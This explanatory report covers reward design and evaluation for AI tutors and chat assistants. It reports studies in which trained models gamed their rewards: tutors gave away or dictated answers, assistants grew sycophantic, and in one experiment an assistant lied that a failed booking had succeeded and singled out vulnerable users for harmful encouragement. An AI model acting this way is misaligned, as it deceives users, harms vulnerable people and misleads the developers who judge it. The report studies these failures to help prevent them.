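4. The training algorithm compares eight conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better ones more likely.

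The reward is the solve rate, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if the judges reject the conversation:

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{rejected}]$$

The penalty, λ, is needed because a student who can see the answer only has to copy it. In an invented example, a student gets 95% right after being told the answer and 60% after being guided towards it. The reward is 0.95 − λ for telling and 0.60 for guiding, so telling scores higher unless λ is above 0.35. On a harder problem, where guidance gets the student to only 20%, λ has to be above 0.75. If the judges also miss a fifth of the cases where the tutor gives the answer away, λ has to be above about 0.94. The right penalty therefore depends on the problem, the student and how often the judges miss these cases.

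Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the same model with several penalties and tested each version on 500 new problems.

| Penalty (λ) | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 points | 29% |
| 0 | 36 points | 90% |
| 0.5 | 31 points | 25% |
| 0.75 | 25 points | 11% |
| 1.0 | 25 points | 18% |
| 1.25 | 29 points | 15% |
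| 1.5 | 21 points | 5% |

Before training, the model gave away answers in fewer than a third of conversations. Training without a penalty taught it to do so more often. That version also produced the largest rise in the student's solve rate, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have chosen it.

With larger penalties, the tutor mostly gave away fewer solutions, though the decline wasn't steady, and the solve rate tended to fall too. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching. But the solve rate fell partly because the student had fewer answers to copy, so the table can't show how much a larger penalty reduces learning. The same problem affects their results for LearnLM 2.0, a Google tutoring model that gave away under 1% of solutions and raised the solve rate by only 4 points. They suggest that it may withhold too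 much, but a test that favours giving answers would make any tutor that withholds them look ineffective.

### Testing a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that telling the student the answer would no longer raise the score. Their tutor, EDUARDO, teaches one problem, and the simulated student is tested on a variant with different numbers or a different story. For example, the tutor might discuss the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and the test would then ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034, which is 50, so memorizing the first answer wouldn't help.

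The student attempts the variant 16 times before the conversation and 16 times afterwards. In the later attempts, the student can see its own messages from the conversation, but the software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". The tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write something useful.

If $p_0$ is the share of correct attempts before the conversation and $p_1$ the share afterwards, the normalized learning gain is

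$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_1 > p_0 \\[2ex] p_1 - p_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. A student who goes from 4 correct attempts out of 16 to 10 has improved by 0.375 out of a possible 0.75, a gain of 0.5. A student who goes from 12 to 14 has improved by 0.125 out of a possible 0.25, which is also 0.5. Without the division, a tutor would receive a much smaller reward for helping students who were already doing well.

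Normalizing also magnifies the effect of luck. One extra correct attempt out of 16 adds 0.08 to the gain of a student who started with 4 correct, but 0.25 to the gain of one who started with 12. The second line of the formula does not divide losses, because dividing them could produce extreme values. For example, a fall from 90% to 70% would count as −2.

The tutor is rewarded for a student's improvement only if the conversation passes two checks by a judge model. A conversation fails the first check if the tutor says something false or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the second if the tutor gives away the solution, which includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything. Phrasing the key step as a question, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?", also counts as giving it away. A conversation that fails either check receives a reward of −0.2,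 however much the student improved. Overly long messages or hidden reasoning from the tutor also reduce any positive reward.

Hiding the tutor's words still left a loophole. During development, Macina and colleagues saw the tutor give the answer and ask the student to repeat it. The answer then appeared in the student's message, which the software didn't hide. The first check also marks conversations as failed if the tutor dictates what the student should say.

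### What the checks changed

Macina and colleagues retrained the smallest version of EDUARDO with one part of the method removed at a time to find out what each part contributed. The first two columns come from 494 new problems with the simulated student. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a scoring model compared the tutor's next message with a human teacher's message at the same point in a conversation.

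| Version | Normalized gain | Conversations with a handover | Preferred to the human teacher's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No pass-or-fail checks | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Same problem in the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the checks, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but the student's gain was almost the same. Macina and colleagues explain that this student reaches a gain of about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. Hiding the tutor's words prevented telling from earning extra reward, but telling still carried no penalty. Language models begin training with a strong habit of answering questions, and training won't reliably remove a habit that doesn't affect the reward. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the new test ranked telling as equal to teaching instead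 of above it.

The penalty for a failed check is also easier to set than TutorRL's, because telling students the answer earns the tutor nothing extra for the penalty to outweigh. The researchers used the same value for models of four different sizes.

The 13% for the version with visible words is unreliable. In 27% of its turns, that tutor spent so long reasoning that the student received an empty message, which can't reveal anything. Each row also comes from a single training run of one model, so another run might give different figures. The gap between 61% and 31% is too large to come from the choice of test problems, but it could partly reflect differences between runs.

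Even with the checks, EDUARDO handed over many solutions. The largest version did so in 9% of conversations, the same as before training, and the smaller ones in 25% to 32%. These figures depend on a strict definition of a handover. Macina and colleagues found handovers in 83% of TutorRL's conversations, far more than its developers had reported for any version trained with a penalty, probably largely because the definition was stricter. Developers should check how handovers were defined before comparing rates from different papers.

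The simulated gain is also a poor way to choose between tutors. Models that gave the student the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the student's own work on a similar problem. A useful comparison would be a student who works on the first problem without a tutor.

### Why the tutor stopped assigning independent work

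Macina and colleagues classified the largest model's moves before and after training, using conversations with a different simulated student. Explanations fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. The checks penalized both. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the reward had no term for them. These requests raised the reward because a student who justifies an answer writes down reasoning that it can use in the test.

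After training, the tutor no longer asked the student to work independently at all, even though this is useful. Independent work is part of gradually withdrawing help, which helps students over several problems, but each EDUARDO conversation covers only one.

The reward's horizon affects whether a tutor learns to assign independent work. Suppose, for illustration, that asking a student to work alone lowers the gain on the current problem from 0.30 to 0.25, because it leaves less time for guidance, but raises the gain on each of the next four problems by 0.05. Independent work then raises the total gain over the five problems by 0.15. If the reward counts only the first problem, independent work lowers the reward by 0.05, and the tutor learns not to assign it.

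Adding up rewards over several conversations would not be enough to fix this. EDUARDO's simulated student is a frozen model that starts every conversation in the same state, so independent work in one conversation can't improve how it does in the next. To learn fading, the tutor would need a reward that covers several problems and a student that carries what it learned from one to the next. To learn spacing, it would also need a student that forgets, because otherwise scheduling a review would not increase its reward.

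Encouragement was rare before training and stayed rare, at about 2% of moves. The reward had no term for it, and simulated students don't get discouraged. But supportive remarks seemed to help weaker students in the experiments with AutoTutor, so a reward based only on test results may leave out something that real learners need.

Developers may be able to get some of the same teaching behaviour without training. Macina and colleagues tested commercial models on a benchmark of simulated tutoring conversations, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that described what the benchmark scored. When the commercial models had the ordinary prompt, EDUARDO was among the best on every measure. With the detailed prompt, they scored 0.79 to 0.92 on pushing students to reason rigorously, compared with EDUARDO's 0.67. Clear instructions may therefore be a cheaper first step than reinforcement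 learning, though this benchmark didn't measure learning either.

### From simulated students to real ones

The most important limit of TutorRL and EDUARDO is that both learned to teach a language model, in both cases Llama-3.1-8B. Its mistakes in mathematics are genuine, because the researchers didn't tell it to act confused. But as Macina and colleagues acknowledge, it lacks the working memory, emotions and developing misconceptions of a human learner. A tutor trained with only one student may also learn to correct that student's particular weaknesses.

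The simulated student is also unusually cooperative. EDUARDO's student was told that it would be tested and that it was best to collaborate with the teacher. By contrast, most of the Turkish pupils who had a plain chatbot asked it for the answer. A simulated student doesn't get bored or have homework due in an hour, so a tutor can earn a high reward with a style of questioning that would make real students leave.

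The simulated student takes its test immediately, with its own notes in view. Hiding the tutor's words makes this closer to an unaided test, but the test still doesn't measure retention. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that learning should be measured by a delayed test of transfer, and that they had not validated their method with real students. Macina and colleagues tested EDUARDO on other simulated students and on recorded conversations between people, but not on live human learners.

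The stronger evidence from studies with people is about algorithms that make narrower choices. The CK-12 tutor chose from help written by experts, and improved results within a session. In Chung and colleagues' Python course, reinforcement learning set the difficulty of problems, and students did better on an exam taken without AI. Neither trial tested a reward for training a model to write its own teaching messages.

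A developer can still use simulated students to find loopholes cheaply, since a tutor that dictates answers to a language model would probably do the same to a child. The developer can also use them to rule out versions of the tutor that make mathematical errors or give away most solutions. To choose among the remaining versions, the developer has to test real learners after a delay and without help. The results may be too slow and noisy to use as a reward for every message, but they can show which reward produced the better tutor.

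## Running a trial that can detect lost learning

Even a randomized trial can miss lost learning. Struggling learners may leave before the test, or the trial may include too few classes to tell a real loss from chance. A developer can guard against both by planning five steps before the trial starts:

1. Choose the unaided test, its date and the main comparison, and publish the plan.
2. Randomly assign students to versions, or whole classes if classmates would share the tool.
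3. Record how much each group uses the tool and what other work it replaces.
4. Test everyone after the delay, including people who quit.
5. Compare everyone assigned to one version with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they used it.

Publishing the plan stops a developer from picking whichever result looks best. If a tutor has no effect and the developer checks ten unrelated measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. The delay before the test and the type of problem on it should match when and how learners will need the material.

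A trial needs far fewer students if it assigns them individually rather than by class. But when instructors build a tool into the whole course, as in the 19-university trial by Li and colleagues, assigning by class is the only practical choice.

Without records of use, a developer can't tell whether a tool failed to teach or was never opened. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave elementary pupils session time for an AI literacy platform. Nearly half of those who got no encouragement from a human tutor never used it.

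Comparing users with non-users undoes the randomization. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes Goblins, a mathematics site available to 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but they may simply have been more motivated.

A randomized trial offers a better way to estimate the effect on users:

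$$\text{effect on users} = \frac{\text{average score if assigned the tool} - \text{average score if not}}{\text{share of the assigned group who used it}}$$

If assignment raises the average by 0.06 SD and 40% of the assigned students use the tool, the effect on users is 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15 SD. This calculation assumes that nobody in the other group used the tool and that assignment made no difference to students who didn't use it.

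### Learners who quit

In an invented example, a developer gives five learners an easier version of a tutor and five similar learners a harder one. Both versions teach equally well. The table shows what each group would score if everyone stayed.

| Learner | Score on the first day | Unaided score a month later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% |
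| 5 | 80% | 90% |

Everyone with the easier version takes the final test, and they average 60%. With the harder version, learner 1 gets discouraged and quits, and the other four average 67.5%. Attrition bias makes the harder version look 7.5 percentage points better, although it taught nobody anything extra. Even if it had taught everyone 5 points less, the remaining four would have averaged 62.5%, still above the easier version's 60%.

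Random reference questions, like those in the geography tutor, can expose the problem. In the invented example, asking them on the first day would show that the four who stayed with the harder version started at 57.5% and the five with the easier version started at 50%. Both groups gained 10 points. Asking them regularly also gives the developer a recent score for everyone who quits.

But adjusting for starting scores can't correct for every difference between pupils who stay and those who leave. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes this problem in a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy offers alongside its practice problems. The pupils were in remedial mathematics classes, which they could leave once their scores rose far enough. If the tutor worked, the pupils it helped most would leave first, so even among pupils with the same starting score,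 those who remained would be the ones it had helped least.

Oreopoulos and Low kept pupils in the analysis after they left the remedial classes. By the last term, 40% of the sample had left. Among pupils still in the classes, those assigned to Khanmigo had started the term 0.09 SD behind the control group, twice the gap in the full sample. Restricting the analysis to these pupils hardly changed the estimated effect, so the bias was small. The researchers could check this only because the district also tested pupils who had left the classes.

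A developer without a school district's help can pay quitters to take the test, or ask permission to use exam results that schools already collect. If there are too many quitters to follow up with, it is better to follow up thoroughly with a random sample than to accept whoever replies. If 200 people quit and the developer tests a random 40 of them, each of the 40 scores counts five times in the average.

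When some learners' results are still missing, the developer can calculate how much their absence might affect the findings. In the GCSE science trial described in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, 929 pupils took the first test and 644 took the last. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the AI tutor group lost 27.7%. The AI tutor group scored 0.33 SD higher.

Suppose the tutor led some pupils to take the last test who would otherwise have missed it, and caused nobody to miss it. Those extra pupils would make up about 7.6% of the tutored pupils who took the test. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, leaving them out would cut the effect to roughly 0.17 SD if they were the highest scorers, or raise it to nearly 0.5 SD if they were the lowest. So the unequal loss of pupils alone probably doesn't explain the result. The calculation would fail if the tutor also caused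 some pupils to miss the test, because the two groups could then differ by more than that 7.6%.

### How many classes a trial needs

If a trial assigns students individually, the number it needs in each group is about

$$n = \frac{15.7}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. To detect 0.2 SD, a developer needs about 392 students per group.

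Assigning whole classes takes more students, because classmates share a teacher and often a similar background. A second student from the same class adds less information than one from elsewhere. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of students tested per class, and $\rho$ is the within-class correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If classes have 25 students and $\rho$ is 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6, so each group needs about 1,800 students, or 72 classes.

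Larger classes barely reduce the number of classes required. With 50 students per class, the trial would still need about 66 classes per group. Detecting a smaller effect requires far more classes. To detect an effect of 0.1 SD, the median Kraft found for education trials, the developer would need nearly 290 classes of 25 students in each group.

A test before the trial can greatly reduce these numbers, because much of the variation in final scores reflects what students already knew. In the Khanmigo trial, accounting for earlier scores cut the standard error of the estimated effect from 0.046 to 0.019 SD. Without those scores, the trial would have needed nearly six times as many classes for the same precision.

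### An AI assistant and lower grades

In autumn 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant used GPT-4o and answered students' questions from materials the instructor selected. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, compares results for 2,379 undergraduates. The figures below come from the part of the trial in which instructors taught sections of the same course.

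| Outcome | Difference with access to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Final grades | −0.37 SD |
| Pages viewed on the course site | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online course activities | −0.90 SD |

Across the full sample, which included instructors teaching similar but not identical courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, but the drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

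Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those used it in just one session. If the assistant lowered grades only for its users, then by the earlier formula an average loss of 0.37 SD would mean a loss of about 2.5 SD per user, enough to take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class. Bartanen considers such a large effect from so little use reason enough to doubt the findings.

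The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but didn't use it. So if the effect is real, something other than students' own use of the assistant must have caused most of it. For example, instructors might have taught or set work differently because they expected students to use it.

Chance differences between instructors could also explain the result. The trial had about 79 students per instructor. If the within-class correlation were 0.1, the design effect would be 8.8, and the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 assigned individually. University instructors usually grade their own students, so a few strict graders in one group could lower its average without anyone learning less. The Air Force Academy's shared exams avoided this problem.

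The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring that guides students towards answers. The assistant answered directly by default, and Bartanen notes that only two instructors had it in tutoring mode at the end of term. Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11.3% involved practice or test preparation and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

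The drop in participation is hard to interpret too. The measure counts discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes on the course site. It misses problems solved on paper, study groups, visits to the instructor's office and conversations with other chatbots. It also depends on the instructor, because replacing online quizzes with paper ones lowers measured participation even if students do the same work.

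Some of the decline in page views may be harmless. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who asks the assistant when an essay is due has no need to open the course page. In their survey of the classes with access, students who used the assistant were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructor fewer questions about the content. That could be more harmful, and it would not appear in the site's logs. But students chose whether to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed anyway.

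None of this measures retention. A final grade combines work from a whole term, possibly including homework done with AI. The researchers could learn more by giving all the students the same unaided test the following term, or by comparing their grades in later courses as Carrell and West did.

### A tutor that students rarely asked

The Khanmigo trial ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two year groups in each school to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Students could open Khanmigo with one click, and it gave them hints and questions instead of answers. The other year groups kept their usual remedial work, which often included practice software without an AI tutor.

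Access to the programme raised scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by 0.08 SD in the second year, when pupils practised more. The effect is small and only borderline significant. The researchers estimate that taking part for the whole second year would have raised scores by 0.14 SD.

Khanmigo itself probably contributed little to this. In the second year, 96% of the pupils whose messages the researchers analysed tried it at least once. But the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake.

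| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort reply, such as "idk" | 12.6% |
| Off-task message | 9.3% |

These categories don't cleanly separate engaged pupils from the rest, because a tutor that asks questions will get many short answers, including from pupils who are thinking hard.

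The Khan Academy practice problems alone could account for the whole gain, without any contribution from Khanmigo, the AI tutor. Pupils in the programme spent about 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, and each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor had found about 0.005 SD an hour on average, and up to 0.009 SD in classrooms that used it most efficiently. Attendance at the remedial sessions was 94% in both groups, so the practice replaced other remedial work instead of adding to it. A third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo would have tested directly whether the tutor contributed to the gain.

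The trial doesn't show whether the gains lasted. Pupils who had been in the programme in the first year started the second no further ahead than those who had not (a difference of 0.005 SD, with a standard error of 0.030). But the first-year gain was only 0.02 SD, too small for the trial to distinguish a gain that lasted from one that vanished over the summer. A trial has to detect a clear gain at the end of practice before it can measure how fast that gain fades.

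### Lessons led by a teacher

In Sierra Leone, teachers used an AI tutor in lessons instead of leaving pupils to ask for help. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. The researchers randomly chose half the classes to use Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that coaches pupils through problems, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their normal lessons. Access to Guided Learning raised scores by a statistically significant 0.26 SD.

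Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* also reports that pupils used the tool for an average of 15 hours in total, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for. Together with the Khanmigo results, this is a reason to plan when pupils will use a tutor instead of only giving them access. But the two trials can't show how much of the difference in results came from the teachers, because they also differed in the tutor, the country, the pupils' prior knowledge and what the control classes were doing. In Sierra Leone, the teachers in the Gemini group had received extra training, so the 0.26 SD is the effect of the whole programme.

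Missing pupils add some uncertainty. The AEA RCT Registry, a public record of randomized trials, lists 1,637 pupils who took the final test and a balanced panel of 1,423. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) analyses the panel, which leaves out about a fifth of those who enrolled. If similar pupils were missing from both trial groups, the comparison would still be fair. The researchers can check whether the result changes when they add the 214 pupils who took the final test but were not in the panel.

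The final test came at the end of the programme, so the trial shows that pupils learned more but not how much they retained. To measure retention, the researchers would need to test both groups again months later. Organisers often promise the control classes the tool as soon as the trial ends, which is fair to those pupils but leaves no control group for a later test. A developer who wants to measure retention can schedule the second test before the control classes get the tool.

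### When there is no time to wait

Developers often have to choose between versions within weeks, long before results from a delayed test are available. They can instead use a surrogate measure, which is a short-term measure used to predict a change's effect on a later outcome. To validate a surrogate, developers can take past randomized experiments that recorded both it and the later outcome, and run the same check as for ratings: how well does a change's effect on the surrogate predict its effect on the later outcome? It is best to fit this relationship on some experiments and test it on others.

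A measure, like a rating, can fail this check even if it predicts which students will do well. Few complicated measures seem worth the trouble. Prihar (2023), in *Integrating Personalized Learning into Online Education through Content Aggregation, Data Mining*, looked for surrogates for students' scores on a test after an ASSISTments assignment. None of the candidates he built from students' behaviour, including machine-learning models, did better than checking whether the student got the next problem right. But the test came after a single assignment, so next-problem correctness would still need to be checked against a test weeks later.

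Even a surrogate that passes can stop working once a developer optimizes for it. Suppose a change to the tutor raises the short-term score by

$$S = L + G$$

where $L$ is the part that comes from learning and also shows up on the later test, and $G$ is everything else, such as a hint that makes the next answer easier to guess. Suppose also that $L$ and $G$ are unrelated, follow bell curves and average zero across the changes the developer tries. The expected gain on the later test is then

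$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid S] = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_G^2}\,S$$

where $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_G$ are the standard deviations of the two parts. If they were 2 and 1 percentage points in past experiments, the fraction is 0.8, and a change that raises short-term scores by 5 points should raise later scores by 4. Now the developer lets an algorithm search thousands of hints, including many that partly reveal the answer, and $\sigma_G$ grows to 4. The fraction falls to 0.2, so the same 5 points now predict a later gain of only 1. If hints that reveal more also teach less, the largest short-term gains could even come with losses later.

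The CK-12 tutor may have found changes like this when it learned to reveal the first letter of an answer. The later benefit can be uncertain even without such a search. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district as the Khanmigo trial. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, AI help made pupils more accurate on the next question, but its effects on a short test a week later were small and imprecisely estimated. The later benefit may be real, but a developer who measured only accuracy on the next question would have been too confident about it.

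A developer who relies on a surrogate can keep giving the delayed test to a random sample of learners on each new version. The results will come too late to help decide whether to release that version, but the developer can use them to check whether the surrogate still predicts later learning. If its predictions get worse, the developer can stop optimizing for it and return to the last version that did well on the delayed test.

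## What happens when assistants are trained on user approval

When developers train an AI assistant on its users' approval, it tends to become more agreeable. In experiments, people preferred agreeable assistants even when those assistants left them more stubborn in a quarrel or less satisfied with their social lives. But there is less evidence of lasting harm than there is for tutors, and for many tasks a satisfied user is a good sign that the assistant did its job.

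### From ratings to rewards

Developers measure approval in two main ways. They show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better, or they let users react to a single answer with a thumbs-up or an emoji. Most answers get no reaction, but training needs a score for every answer, so developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict how people would react.

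With comparisons, the reward model usually gives each answer a score $s$. Training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices through the formula

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that 73% of people would choose A. With a two-point lead, it predicts 88%.

For reactions to single answers, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe the whole process at Meta:

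1. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could put a heart on an answer, and did so for about 0.1% of answers.
2. The researchers collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, an answer, and whether it got a heart. They included extra hearts so that these made up 10% of the examples.
3. They trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart.
4. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and training made answers like it more likely. Other reward models did the same for helpfulness and safety on other prompts.

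In a live test, Han and colleagues compared an assistant trained without the heart reward with two trained with it. The version with a small weight on hearts got 9.7% more of them, and the version with three times that weight got 28% more. If the starting rate was still about 0.1%, a 28% increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 answers.

Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the one trained without hearts, and the larger weight reduced helpfulness more. Their tone also became more bubbly. Users often give a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and with too much weight on hearts, the assistant began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which can earn hearts without improving the answer. The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart.

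### What a rating leaves out

The examples used to train a reward model end with the rating, so they leave out whatever happens to the user afterwards. Suppose a user asks whether to send her brother an angry message. An answer has an immediate value to her, $v_0$, and a later value, $v_1$, which depends on what happens when she acts on it. At the moment of rating she has only a forecast of the later value, $\hat v_1$:

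$$\text{rating} = v_0 + \hat v_1 \qquad\qquad \text{actual value} = v_0 + v_1$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Immediate value | Later value she expects | Actual later value | Rating | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that she should send it | 3 | 0 | −4 | 3 | −1 |
| Suggests waiting a day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When users misjudge how an answer will affect them later, training on their ratings can favour the answer that is worse for them. Collecting more ratings won't help if most users make the same mistake. But if users forecast well, or if an answer's value depends little on what happens later, their ratings will match its actual value.

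Developers can use a later signal, such as whether the user comes back. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them at a higher rate on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of being active that week. But return visits measure engagement, and someone may keep returning to an assistant that gives bad advice. Han and colleagues caution that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual answers.

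### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has not published a test that separates their effects, so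 the thumbs ratings may be only part of the cause.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company put more weight on the users' reactions and released it.

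The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on much the same signal. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If users tend to rate flattery highly, training on ratings will produce more flattery, and the resulting model will look better in a trial that counts ratings.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, without any long-term study, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy one compliment but be tired of compliments by the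 twentieth conversation.

OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when trials with users look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

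### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what training on approval can do when some users reward harmful answers. They started with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

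| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing that the booking had worked | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Conversations in which they tried it and enjoyed it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
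| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

Users in the booking example couldn't see the error message, so when they rated the assistant, they had no way of knowing it had lied. They didn't have to be gullible or short-sighted to be misled.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that they would reward the assistant for encouraging a harmful habit. User descriptions hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harmful habits in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

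A hypothetical example shows why such a small share of vulnerable users was enough. Suppose one user in 50 is vulnerable, and these users give encouragement an average rating of 0.9 and honest advice 0.3, while all other users give encouragement 0.3 and honest advice 0.9. An assistant that always encourages averages 0.31, and one that is always honest averages 0.888. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers averages 0.9, so training favours it. A developer who compared the last two assistants would see the average rating rise by 0.012, with no sign that the assistant was harming the vulnerable users.

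Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original. Filtering out bad conversations during training helped in some settings, but in the booking task it taught the assistant to steer users away from booking rather than lie to them.

The experiment shows that training can lead an assistant to find and exploit users who reward bad behaviour, even if nobody intends it to. It can't show how often real people reward such behaviour, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk is lower when developers train on feedback from paid raters, because the assistant usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

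### Flattery and personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). Half the participants got a version instructed to treat what they had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half got one instructed to treat it as the opposite.

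| Participants' answers after the chat | Flattering version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

Flattery had larger effects on the first two measures in two other experiments, where people imagined themselves in conflicts from the Reddit forum. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

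These results show that flattery can raise ratings while making people less willing to repair a relationship. However, the researchers asked about intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologized. They also had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving version, which condemned everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong.

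Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed both weaknesses. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. People with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

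After each session, people with the flattering AI felt more understood, found the conversation more helpful and felt better than those with the neutral one. They were also more inclined to act on its advice. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70, an effect of 0.20 SD. Their preference for getting advice from friends and family rather than the AI was also weaker than the neutral group's.

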